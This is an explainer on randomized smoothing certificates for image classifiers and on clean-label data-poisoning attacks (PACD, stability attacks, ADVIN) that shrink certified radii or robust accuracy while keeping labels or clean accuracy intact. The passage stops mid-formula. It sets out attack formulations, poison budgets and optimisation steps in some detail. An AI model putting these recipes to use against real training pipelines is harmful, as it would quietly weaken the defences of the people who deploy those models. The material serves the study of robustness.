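# Data poisoning that shrinks the certified radii of randomized smoothing

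## What randomized smoothing certifies and where training data enters

Randomized smoothing is a machine learning method that adds a guarantee to a classifier's answer. For a given input, it returns a label and a distance, and no change to the input shorter than that distance can alter the label. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with a model's training examples before the model learns from them. The guaranteed distance depends on the model's behaviour, which comes from its training data, so an attacker who can alter that data can make the distances much smaller. The guarantee at those smaller distances is still mathematically true.

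Randomized smoothing is a response to adversarial examples. An attacker can usually alter a photograph that a neural network labels correctly so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network mislabels it. Researchers often measure such a perturbation by its Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm), which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1.0 can change one value across its whole range, or a thousand values by about 3% of the range each. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) report in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* that modern classifiers often have an accuracy near 0% against adversarial perturbations of length only 0.5.

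Many early defences were training recipes that seemed to work until someone built a stronger attack. A certified defence comes with a proof that the predicted label is constant within some distance of a particular input, so no later attack within that distance can succeed. Such proofs are very hard to get for large neural networks. In randomized smoothing, the proof instead applies to a different classifier that uses the network as a component.

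### The guarantee

The base classifier f is the trained network, which takes an input and returns a label. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often across copies of an input x with Gaussian noise added. That is, g(x) is the label c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c), where η is noise drawn independently for every pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation σ that the user picks.

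Other researchers had already proved guarantees for this construction, but with smaller distances than it deserves. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact one. Their theorem gives the certified radius, the distance around x within which g provably keeps its label:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here pA is the probability that f gives a noisy copy of x the most common label, and pB is the same probability for the runner-up. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and its inverse Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.80) is about 0.84, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, and it goes to infinity as the probability approaches 1. So the radius grows with the noise level and with how much more often f gives the most common label than the runner-up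 under noise.

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels, A and B. Suppose all anyone knows about f is that it returns A on a share pA of the noisy copies of x. Now move the input by a perturbation δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves along with it, and some of label A's share may drop out. How much could drop out at worst? The region where f returns A might have any shape at all, so one has to find the shape that loses the most. That shape contains the points where the old cloud is densest relative to the new one, and for two Gaussian clouds of equal width this ratio depends only on how far along the direction of δ a point lies. So the worst region is a half-space: everything on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. (This is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of hypothesis tests.) For that worst region, A's share after the move is

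Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. The share is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA). Any other f with the same pA has at least as large a share left, so g keeps label A for every f.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a second proof that makes the formula for more than two labels easier to understand. It shows that Φ⁻¹ of a label's probability under noise can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Over a distance r, the top label's value can therefore fall, and the runner-up's rise, by at most r/σ each. The two values cannot meet before r reaches (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), which is R.

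Both proofs use only f's label probabilities around x, so they hold for a network of any architecture and size, trained on any data. The result is also tight, because for every perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same pA and pB whose smoothed label changes. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires knowing more about f. A particular network's smoothed label may well stay the same beyond R, so the certified radius is a lower bound on the true robust distance.

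### From samples to a radius

For a neural network nobody can compute pA exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, in a procedure they call CERTIFY, with these usual settings:

1. Run 100 noisy copies of x through f and take the most frequent label as a guess at A.
2. Run 100,000 fresh noisy copies through f and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on pA with error rate α = 0.001.
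4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain, meaning return no prediction at all.

Using fresh samples in the second step avoids bias in the estimate, since the most common label in the first hundred samples may have led by luck. If the guess is wrong, the bound will almost always fall below one half and the procedure abstains. With probability at least 99.9% over the random noise, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a label that g keeps throughout the stated radius.

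The radius in the last step has no pB term because CERTIFY does not estimate the runner-up's share. It sets pB to 1 − pA, as if every noisy copy not labeled A had received the same other label. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(pA). This is safe because the real runner-up cannot have a larger share, but it can understate the radius. For an input with pA = 0.45 and pB = 0.20, the full formula allows a radius of 0.36σ, while CERTIFY abstains. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) works on recovering this loss. This is difficult because separate confidence bounds for every label have to share one error budget, which leaves little for each label on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs with a thousand classes.

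Sampling also limits the radius that CERTIFY can report. The limit is reached when all n samples get label A. If the true probability of A were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ. The lower confidence bound is the value of p at which pⁿ equals α, so it is α^(1/n). With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the bound is 0.999931, and Φ⁻¹ of it is about 3.81. No input can then get a radius above 3.81σ, even if f returns the same label everywhere and the true radius is infinite. With 10,000 samples, a common choice to save computation, the limit is 3.20σ. More samples raise the limit very slowly. Cohen and colleagues give roughly 100,000 samples for a radius of 4σ, but the formula gives about 218,000.

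Now an example, with σ = 0.5. Suppose f labels 99% of the noisy copies of some image "ship". The radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. Suppose that a different base classifier labels only 80% of them "ship". The radius is 0.5 × 0.842, or about 0.42. Both smoothed classifiers return "ship". The worst-case expression from the proof shows what the difference amounts to. Move the image by a length of 0.5, and in the first case at least 91% of the noisy copies still come out as "ship". In the second case the guaranteed share is 44%, which is no longer a majority, so the theorem offers nothing at that distance. (These figures treat pA as known. If 99% and 80% were the observed shares among 100,000 samples, the confidence bound would take less than 0.02 off either radius.)

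### Training the base classifier for noise

CERTIFY takes f, σ, x and the sampling settings as inputs, but not the training set. Training data can therefore affect the radius only by changing f and thereby pA.

That influence is large, because a network trained without noise does badly on noisy images. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise almost never leaves a point near where it started. A picture in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 pixel values, so noise with σ = 0.25 typically has a length of about 14, while the largest radius CERTIFY can report at that σ is 0.95. The noisy copies lie far from the normal training images, and normal training doesn't determine how the network classifies them. The theorem still holds, but CERTIFY returns a radius close to zero or abstains. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) report in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing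 based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* that the average radius for the "ship" class of CIFAR-10 was close to zero after standard training and about 0.5 when they trained the same network on noisy images.

Gaussian augmentation is a simple remedy. At every training step, the developer adds fresh noise with the same σ as at certification to each training image, keeps the label, and minimizes the usual cross-entropy loss. Cohen and colleagues used this to certify 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, with a smoothed classifier that correctly classified 67% of unperturbed images. They suspected that training to increase the certified radius directly could work better.

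SmoothAdv, by Salman and colleagues, adds adversarial examples to training. For each training image, it searches nearby for the point where the smoothed classifier does worst, following gradients averaged over a handful of noisy copies, and then trains f on noisy versions of that point. The search has to target the smoothed classifier, since Salman and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training of f alone led to noticeably smaller certificates. On CIFAR-10, their best models raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 43% to 58%. The certificate still comes from CERTIFY, and adversarial training improves it by giving the base classifier a higher pA.

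*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) drops the search and instead adds a penalty to the training loss for every correctly classified training image whose radius is below a target. The radius computed by counting labels has no usable gradient, so *MACER* replaces the counts with the network's softmax outputs (its scores, turned into probabilities), averaged over 16 noisy copies of each image on CIFAR-10. The penalty stops once an image's radius reaches the target, which keeps the optimizer away from the region near pA = 1 where the slope of Φ⁻¹ grows without bound.

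Zhai and colleagues compared the three on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. The middle columns give the share of test images that CERTIFY labelled correctly with at least the stated radius.

| Training method | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Average radius | Training hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian augmentation | 75% | 60% | 43% | 26% | 0.416 | 1.3 |
| SmoothAdv | 74% | 67% | 57% | 47% | 0.538 | 82.9 |
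| MACER | 81% | 71% | 59% | 43% | 0.556 | 61.6 |

All three score zero at a radius of 1.00 because of the sampling ceiling. A larger σ raises the ceiling but lowers accuracy. At σ = 1.00, Gaussian augmentation certified 3% of the images at a radius of 2.25, but it got only 47% right at radius zero.

### Smoothing pipelines in 2025 and 2026

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, divide practice into two main approaches. One is the noise-aware training just described, which is still in regular use. For example, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (November 2026) trains its smoothed models with plain Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25 and certifies its CIFAR-10 models with 100 selection samples, 10,000 estimation samples and α = 0.001. Researchers also keep proposing variants of this training. Jin, Yi and Huang (2025) add a penalty on network weights in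 *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*.

The other line of work puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and treats the two together as the base classifier f. The theorem still applies because f can be any classifier. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced this approach, using denoisers trained for the purpose. Carlini and colleagues then noticed that diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, could serve as the denoiser. They take a pretrained diffusion model, find the step in its schedule whose noise level matches σ, denoise each noisy copy in a single pass, and give the result to a pretrained classifier. Without any retraining, they certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, which was 14 percentage points above the previous best by any method. Specially trained models still did better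 at a radius of 3.

Recent work mostly refines this design. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the denoiser estimates the noise inaccurately, so the classifier receives slightly wrong images. They train the classifier against the worst of those errors. Sun, Mao and Vechev let σ vary from input to input. A second smoothed model selects σ, CERTIFY runs on both models, and the final radius is the smaller of the two radii. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, aim to avoid both noise training and the tens of thousands of network passes per input. They approximate the distribution of f's outputs under noise and sample from the approximation, so their radius depends on how close the approximation is to the true pA.

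Denoiser pipelines change where training data enters. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Carlini and colleagues took the diffusion model from an earlier project, and their main classifier was a public download that had been pretrained on a much larger image collection and then fine-tuned. The person who runs CERTIFY on such a system may have trained none of it, but pA depends on every dataset used to train its parts. Whether poison in one of those datasets would shrink the radii needs separate testing, since Mehra and colleagues experimented on Gaussian augmentation, SmoothAdv and MACER.

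### Poisoning and the metrics

Data poisoning is any attack that works by changing the training data. Mehra and colleagues note that an attacker can easily do this by putting images online for developers to scrape or by contributing bad examples to a crowdsourced collection. A clean-label poison is a training example whose features the attacker has changed slightly while its label stays correct. For example, a picture of a ship with a faint pattern over it is still correctly labeled "ship", so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. The poison budget limits how many examples the attacker may change and by how much. Typically the attacker may replace n examples xᵢ with altered versions uᵢ, as long as the size of each change, ‖uᵢ − xᵢ‖, stays below a fixed bound. Mehra and colleagues' attack, PACD (Poisoning Against Certified Defenses), uses clean-label poisons to reduce the certified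 radii of a whole class.

Three numbers measure such an attack's effect on a model. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model labels correctly, whether or not they get a radius. Approximate certified accuracy is the share that CERTIFY labels correctly with a radius above zero. It is approximate because CERTIFY works from samples and has its small error rate. (Cohen and colleagues use the same term for the share at or above any chosen radius, as in the table.) Average certified radius, or ACR, is the mean radius over the test set, counting misclassified inputs and abstentions as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. ACR is usually the main figure reported, but Sun, Mao and colleagues object in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) that easy inputs dominate it.

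An example with four test images and σ = 0.5 shows how ACR can fall while clean and certified accuracy stay the same. Two images get the right label, with pA of 0.99 and 0.80. A third gets the right label more often than any other, but on only 45% of its noisy copies, so CERTIFY abstains. The smoothed classifier gets the fourth wrong. (That wrong label may still have a large certified radius, since the theorem guarantees that a label is constant, whether right or wrong.) Clean accuracy is 75%, approximate certified accuracy is 50%, and ACR is (1.16 + 0.42 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 0.40. If pA for the first image drops from 0.99 to 0.80, ACR falls to 0.21 and neither accuracy changes.

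## How a radius can shrink while the label stays the same

Poisoning can shrink a smoothed classifier's certified radii without changing its labels because four quantities that describe the classifier can change separately. The first two are the label and the certified radius, which CERTIFY reports for a single input. The third is the true distance to the decision boundary, which is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the smoothed label. This distance usually can't be computed for a neural network. The fourth is accuracy, which is measured over a whole test set.

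### Which quantities can change alone

The certified radius can change while the network, the label and the boundary stay fixed, for example when CERTIFY uses fewer noisy samples. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes attacks on the random number generator that make CERTIFY report a radius that is too large or too small. Using more information than pA can also give a larger radius for the same classifier. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes earlier work that did this by adding first-order information, meaning how fast the label's probability changes as the input moves.

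The true distance to a change in the smoothed label can also change while the certified radius stays the same. Suppose inputs are single numbers, σ is 1, and the base classifier returns label A for every number below 1. At the input 0, pA is 0.841 and the certified radius is 1.0, which is also the true distance because the smoothed label changes at 1. Now suppose a different base classifier returns A only between −1.41 and 1.41. At 0, pA and the certified radius are the same as before, but the smoothed label stays A out to about 1.40. An attacker who could turn the second classifier into the first would cut the true distance by almost 30% without changing the certified radius.

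With real networks, the certified radius tends to be close to the distance to the nearest adversarial example. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* notes that Cohen and colleagues found adversarial examples much more often once they allowed perturbations larger than the certified radius.

Accuracy can stay the same while radii fall, as in the earlier example with four test images. It also stays the same if the poisoned model gains as many correct predictions as it loses. Accuracy can also differ between models with the same average radius. Sun and colleagues report two models, trained identically except for one setting, that both have an ACR of 0.738. One labelled 58.0% of the test images correctly with a certificate, and the other 61.4%. The less accurate model had the same average because more of its radii were large. A radius of at least 1.75 was certified for 21.8% of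 its images, against 19.2% for the other model.

### A linear classifier in one dimension

Mehra and colleagues analysed a case small enough to solve by hand, in which each input is a single number. There are n negative training points (label −1) and n positive ones (label +1), and the positive points lie further to the right on average. The victim fits a line f(x) = wx + b by least squares, choosing w and b to minimize the average of (f(x) − y)², where y is the label. The predicted label is the sign of f(x), which changes at the threshold t = −b/w.

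To find t, note that the errors f(x) − y of a least-squares line sum to zero over the training set. The labels sum to zero as well, because the classes have equal size. So the values f(x) must also sum to zero, and a straight line can only do that if it crosses zero at the mean of all the inputs. The threshold is therefore the midpoint between the two class means. (Gaussian augmentation doesn't change this on average, since the added noise has mean zero.)

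Smoothing doesn't move the threshold either. If a point x lies to the left of t, Gaussian noise leaves it on the left with probability Φ((t − x)/σ). That probability is pA, so the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(pA) is t − x for any σ. For a linear classifier, the certified radius therefore equals the true distance to the boundary, apart from sampling error in CERTIFY.

The attacker may move each negative training point by at most ε and wants to minimize the average radius of negative test points. Moving t to the left lowers this average, because every negative test point that keeps its label loses as much radius as t moves, and every one that t passes is mislabeled and counts as zero. Since t depends only on the sum of the training points, the attacker should shift every negative training point left by the full ε, away from the positive class. This lowers the mean of the negative class by ε and the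 mean of all the data by ε/2, and t moves left by ε/2. This is the main case of Mehra and colleagues' Theorem 1.

The poisoned training set looks easier than the original because its classes are further apart. But the test points have not moved, and the threshold is now closer to the negative ones.

Suppose ε is 0.4 and the class means are 0 and 2, so the clean threshold is 1.0. Poisoning moves the negative training mean to −0.4, so the threshold becomes (−0.4 + 2)/2 = 0.8. A negative test point at 0.5 is still classified as negative, but its radius falls from 0.5 to 0.3. With σ = 0.5, the share of its noisy copies that get the right label falls from 84% to 73%.

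Other test points fare differently:

| Test point | True class | Radius before | Radius after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | negative | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | negative | 0.1 | 0 (wrong label) |
| 0.9 | positive | 0 (wrong label) | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | positive | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Accuracy over these four points stays at 75%, and ACR stays at 0.275. But the negative class's ACR falls from 0.30 to 0.15, while the positive class's rises from 0.25 to 0.40. An attack on one class can therefore leave the average over all classes unchanged.

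If no test point lies in the band that the threshold crosses, here between 0.8 and 1.0, every test point keeps its label. Accuracy then stays the same, and every correctly labelled negative point loses exactly ε/2 of its radius. If there are test points in the band, overall accuracy stays the same only if as many points become correctly labelled as become mislabelled, as in the table. The shift can't correct the label of any negative point, so accuracy on the negative class stays the same only if none of its test points lie in the band.

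In this example, the radius also measures how much poison a label can withstand. The point at 0.5 starts with a radius of 0.5, so its label flips only once the threshold has moved by 0.5, which takes ε = 1.0. In general, this amount of poison is much harder to calculate. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that finding it for a linear classifier's prediction is NP-complete, and gives methods for computing lower and upper bounds. Its results cover only the label. At ε = 0.9, the point at 0.5 would keep its label, but its radius would have fallen to 0.05.

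### Larger shifts and fewer poisons

In the second case of Theorem 1, ε is at least as large as the gap between the class means, and the attacker can also push every negative training point to the right, past the positive class. This makes the slope w negative, so the classifier labels everything to the right of the threshold negative and everything to the left positive. In the example, this takes an ε of at least 2. With ε = 2.4, the poisoned negative mean is 2.4 and the threshold is 2.2, so a negative test point is labeled correctly only if it lies above 2.2. As long as the slope is negative, pushing further right always hurts the negative class more, which makes the full rightward shift a local optimum. When the slope is positive, the full leftward shift is the attacker's best choice.

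The rightward shift is a cruder attack because it ruins accuracy on the target class and requires changes larger than the difference between the classes. When ε is too small to allow those changes, the leftward shift is the only optimum.

Because only the sum of the training points matters, the attacker can also trade the number of poisons against their size. Shifting half of the negative points by 0.8 moves the threshold exactly as far as shifting all of them by 0.4. Mehra and colleagues' Corollary 2 gives the general rule: poisoning a fraction α of the class with a maximum shift of ε̃ has the same effect as poisoning the whole class with a maximum shift of αε̃. (They state it for shifts large enough to allow both optima, but the algebra for the leftward shift doesn't need that condition.)

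This exact trade depends on least squares, which penalizes a point for lying far from the line even on the correct side, so a few extreme points can pull the line towards them. The logistic loss, the two-class version of the cross-entropy loss used for neural networks, gives such points almost no weight, so a few very strong poisons may not do as much damage as many weak ones.

### A check with two overlapping classes

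Mehra and colleagues compared the theory with logistic regression on two-dimensional data. Each class is a round Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3, centred at (0.2, 0.2) for the target class and (0.8, 0.8) for the other. The attacker may change each coordinate of a target-class training point by up to 0.1.

The boundary lies midway between the two centres, 0.4243 from each. Shifting the target cloud by 0.1 in both coordinates moves its centre by 0.1414 and the boundary by half of that, 0.0707. The distance from the true centre to the boundary should therefore fall from 0.4243 to 0.3536. (The paper prints 0.3546, but its own rule, a reduction of ε/√2, gives 0.3536.) They then solved the attack numerically and certified the resulting classifiers:

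| σ | ACR, clean | ACR, poisoned | Certified accuracy, clean | Certified accuracy, poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.4047 | 0.3585 | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.4139 | 0.3587 | 90.0% | 87.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.4123 | 0.3544 | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The poisoned values are within about 0.005 of the prediction, which Mehra and colleagues call a match. The size of the fall agrees less closely, at 0.046 to 0.058 against a predicted 0.071. Part of the difference arises because the prediction follows the centre of the class, while ACR averages over all the class's points and counts those given the wrong label as zero. Those points have no radius to lose, so the average falls by roughly the shift of the boundary times the accuracy on the class, or about 0.064 here.

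Accuracy fell by about two percentage points because the clouds overlap, so some target-class test points lie in the band that the boundary crosses. Whenever classes overlap, even an attack aimed only at radii is likely to reduce accuracy somewhat.

Neural networks have no such formula. But by attacking smoothed networks, Mehra and colleagues found that poisoning also moved their boundary closer to the target class, which is consistent with the linear case.

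### Strengthening brittle features

In the linear analysis, the target class's accuracy can at best stay the same. A different kind of poisoning can raise accuracy while making a model easier to attack. It targets models trained with adversarial training, which works like SmoothAdv but without the noise. The defence budget is the distance within which the developer searches for the worst version of each training example. The experiments below measure distance by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. They also measure robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still labels correctly after a particular attack has searched for a harmful perturbation.

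Adversarial training limits the damage that clean-label poisoning can do to clean accuracy, but this guarantee does not extend to robustness. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) proves that if an attacker moves each training input by at most ε, adversarial training with a budget of ε minimizes an upper bound on the error on clean data. The original input lies within ε of the poisoned one, so the worst case around the poisoned input is at least as bad as the original. Robustness also depends on perturbed versions of the original, which can lie up to 2ε from the poisoned input and therefore outside the training budget.

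Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, showed that an attacker can exploit this gap, and named the result a stability attack. Their theory uses a simple data model. The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features:

x₁ ~ N(y, σ²)

x₂, …, x_{d+1} ~ N(ηy, σ²), with η much smaller than 1

The first feature is a strong sign of the label. Each of the others is a very weak sign, but together they can be more informative than the first. The natural classifier, which is the most accurate on clean data, therefore uses all the features, with weights (1, η, …, η). The robust classifier uses only the first feature.

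For example, take 3,072 weak features, as many as there are pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, with η = 1/32 and σ = 1/3. The natural classifier is almost never wrong on clean data. Adversarial training on clean data produces the robust classifier, which is right on 99.9% of clean inputs. An attacker who can change each feature of a test input by up to 2η, or 1/16, can make every weak feature point to the wrong label. Under this attack, the natural classifier's accuracy drops below 0.2%, while the robust classifier still gets 99.8% right.

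Suppose the attacker instead poisons the training data, changing each feature by ε, and the victim trains adversarially with the same budget ε. Theorem 1 of this paper proves that pushing every feature towards the wrong label is harmless when ε is at least η/2 and below 1/2. The poison changes the weak features' mean to (η − ε)y, and the worst-case search during training subtracts another ε, which leaves η − 2ε. This is zero or negative, so the best linear classifier drops the weak features.

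In Theorem 2, the attacker does the opposite and pushes every feature towards the correct label, which Tao and colleagues call a hypocritical perturbation. The means become (1 + ε)y and (η + ε)y. The worst-case search subtracts ε from each coefficient, leaving 1 and η, the same as in the clean data. The defence uses its entire budget to cancel the poison, so the victim ends up with the natural classifier, as if there had been no adversarial training.

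A larger budget of ε + η solves the problem because it brings the weak features' mean to exactly zero, so the classifier can ignore them. Theorem 3 proves this and also shows that any smaller budget leaves some weight on every weak feature. For real data η is unknown, but Theorem 4 shows that a budget of 2ε is enough for any data distribution and any attacker limited to ε. All points within ε of the original input lie within 2ε of the poisoned one, so the adversarial loss at 2ε on poisoned data is an upper bound on the adversarial loss at ε on clean data. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will make this upper bound small, and doing so gets harder as the budget grows.

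### Stability attacks on image classifiers

For images, Tao and colleagues first trained a network adversarially with a small budget of 2/255. They then changed every training image by up to 8/255 per pixel value to lower this network's loss on the correct label. The victim trained a new network adversarially with a budget of 8/255. Tao and colleagues measured its robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

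| Dataset | Clean accuracy, clean training | Clean accuracy, poisoned training | Robust accuracy, clean training | Robust accuracy, poisoned training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2% | 88.1% | 47.0% | 35.4% |
| SVHN | 94.0% | 96.1% | 50.5% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.2% | 62.2% | 24.3% | 18.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 49.3% | 55.9% | 18.5% | 12.5% |

Clean accuracy rose on all four datasets, so a developer who looked only at that number would prefer the poisoned model. The poison also worked on network architectures that the attacker had not used. Four earlier poisons, designed to attack ordinary training, left robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 between 44.8% and 47.3%.

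Tao and colleagues also tested whether brittle features explain the result. They used a trained model to perturb images slightly towards randomly chosen classes, gave the images those random labels, and trained a new classifier on them. The new classifier could learn only from the model's brittle features, because what a person can see in the images doesn't match the labels. It labelled 56.8% of the original test images correctly when the perturbations came from the poisoned model, and 27.5% when they came from the clean one. The poisoned model had evidently learned many more brittle features that predict the label.

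A larger budget helped, as the theory suggests. Adversarial training at 14/255 (1.75 times the attacker's limit) raised robust accuracy on the poisoned CIFAR-10 data to 48.6%, slightly above robust accuracy on clean data at the usual budget. Clean accuracy was 80.0%. Adding random noise to the training images while keeping the budget at 8/255 raised robust accuracy by less than one point. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) derives a related trade-off for mislabelled poisons in kernel models, in which adversarial training weakens the poison by making the model less sensitive along the directions the poison uses.

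These attacks assume the attacker controls the whole training set. Tao and colleagues also mixed in clean images and measured robust accuracy with projected gradient descent (PGD), a common step-by-step search for adversarial examples. Robust accuracy was 37.6% with no clean images, 43.7% when a fifth were clean, and 50.6% when four fifths were clean, the same as without poison.

### ADVIN

In *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) reduced robust accuracy far more, but their poison also reduced clean accuracy. Their method, ADVIN, pairs each class with the next one in a fixed order, so in CIFAR-10 "ship" is paired with "truck". The attacker perturbs every ship picture until an adversarially trained network classifies it as a truck, but keeps the label "ship". A network trained on these pictures learns to associate truck features with the label "ship".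 Ship pictures in the test set have ship features, which the network has learned to associate with a different class.

On CIFAR-10, ADVIN reduced robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 51.71% to 0.57% and clean accuracy from 85.14% to 56.52%. Robust accuracy on the training data was above 95%, so training would have seemed to go extremely well. But any check on clean test images would have revealed the problem, so ADVIN is a poor example of labels staying the same.

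The attacker also had a generous limit. The poison could change each pixel value by up to 32/255, while the victim trained and tested at 8/255. When the victim trained at 16/255, robust accuracy was 44.3%, compared with 52.5% for clean data at the same training budget. Theorem 4 would prescribe a budget of 2ε, or 64/255, which can be far more than a victim needs. When a fifth of the training images were clean, training at 8/255 gave 37.9% robust accuracy, slightly better than the 35.2% from training on that clean fifth alone.

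Neither the stability attack nor ADVIN involved a certificate. Robust accuracy counts the images on which a particular attack failed, so it can overstate how many are safe, while certified accuracy can understate that number. The 0.57% robust accuracy does prove that nearly every test image could be misclassified after changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. But these accuracies cannot be converted into certified radii, because the networks were not smoothed and certified radii are measured in Euclidean distance. A change of 8/255 in all 3,072 pixel values has a Euclidean length of 1.74, well above 0.95, the largest radius CERTIFY can report at σ = 0.25.

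### Poison aimed at one image

According to *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024), attacks that perturb a model's training set to lower its overall accuracy usually need to poison all of it. An attacker who targets only one test image can poison much less. In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) poisoned 4% of CIFAR-10 or 0.5% of Tiny ImageNet to make an adversarially trained network give one chosen image a chosen wrong label. When the victim was a ResNet-18, the architecture they used to craft the poison, the attack succeeded in 62.5% of trials on CIFAR-10 and 97.5% on Tiny ImageNet.

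When the victim used a different architecture, VGG-11, the unperturbed image never got the attacker's label. But in one of ten trials on CIFAR-10 and eight of ten on Tiny ImageNet, a perturbation of at most 2/255 per pixel value was enough to produce that label. Testing only the unperturbed image would have missed this. The poison's special design may not fully explain these results, since Witches' Brew, an older attack built for ordinary training, succeeded in five of ten trials on Tiny ImageNet in the same test. In the training run that Zhang and colleagues plot, the poison barely changed clean or robust accuracy over the whole test set.

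## How the bilevel attack chooses its poisons

Neural networks have no formula like the one for the linear classifier, so the attacker has to search for good poisons. To know how a pixel in a training picture affects the certified radius of a different picture, the attacker has to know how changing that pixel would change the trained network. PACD estimates how each pixel value the attacker controls affects the radii, changes all of those values slightly to lower the radii, and repeats.

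### What the attacker knows and may change

Mehra and colleagues assume the attacker has everything the algorithm needs: the training images, some held-out images of the target class, the victim's network architecture, the noise level σ and the training method. For CIFAR-10, they split the usual training set into 45,000 images for training and 5,000 for the attacker to measure radii on, about 500 of which belong to the target class. For MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, they kept 55,000 images for training and 5,000 for the attacker.

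The attacker can change only the training images of the target class, and not their labels. In the main experiments, the attacker alters every image of that class. On CIFAR-10, that is about 4,500 images, or a tenth of the training data. Each pixel value can change by at most ε, which is 0.03 for CIFAR-10 (just under 8/255) and 0.1 for MNIST. The attacker can't alter the victim's random starting weights, the test images or CERTIFY.

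Someone who posts altered pictures online would rarely know the victim's σ or architecture, so an attack that assumes both is close to a worst case for the victim. The attacker must also control a large share of one class.

### The two-level problem

Write xᵢ for an original target-class image, δᵢ for the attacker's change and uᵢ = xᵢ + δᵢ for the poison. θ stands for the network's weights. The attacker's problem is:

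minimize over u: R(D_val; θ\*)

subject to ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε for every i, and

θ\* = argmin over θ of L(D_clean ∪ D_poison; θ)

The first line describes the attacker's goal, where R is the average certified radius that the victim's trained weights θ\* give to the held-out target-class images in D_val. The second line is the poison budget. The last line describes the victim, who trains on clean and poisoned images together to find the weights θ\* that minimize the noise-aware training loss L. With Gaussian augmentation, L is the cross-entropy on noisy copies of the images.

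This is a bilevel problem because the attacker's optimization includes the victim's whole training run as a constraint. The attacker chooses the poisons first, and the victim then trains on them. Mehra and Hamm (2019) note in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* that such problems are NP-hard even when the upper level is linear and the lower level is quadratic. PACD therefore looks for effective poisons, with no guarantee of finding the best ones.

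Nothing in the optimization problem preserves accuracy. A misclassified image counts as having zero radius, so the attacker gains as much from a wrong prediction as from a correct one with zero radius. If the target class keeps its accuracy under this attack, that is because of the data and the budget.

The upper level can also average the certified radius over a different set of images. If D_val contains only one image, the attack targets the radius of that image's prediction.

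### A radius with a usable gradient

To lower R step by step, the attacker needs the gradient of R with respect to the weights. The exact probability pA varies smoothly with the weights, as Zhai and colleagues point out, but an estimate of it from counted labels doesn't. Suppose 16 of 20 noisy copies of a ship picture get the label "ship", so the estimate is 0.80. A tiny change to the weights leaves the count at 16, so the gradient is zero. The estimate changes only when a copy crosses the base classifier's boundary, and then it jumps to 0.75 or 0.85.

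PACD uses the same remedy as MACER, which is to let every noisy copy split its vote. If the network gives label c the score s_c, then the fraction of the copy's vote that goes to c is

z_c = exp(α s_c) / Σₖ exp(α sₖ)

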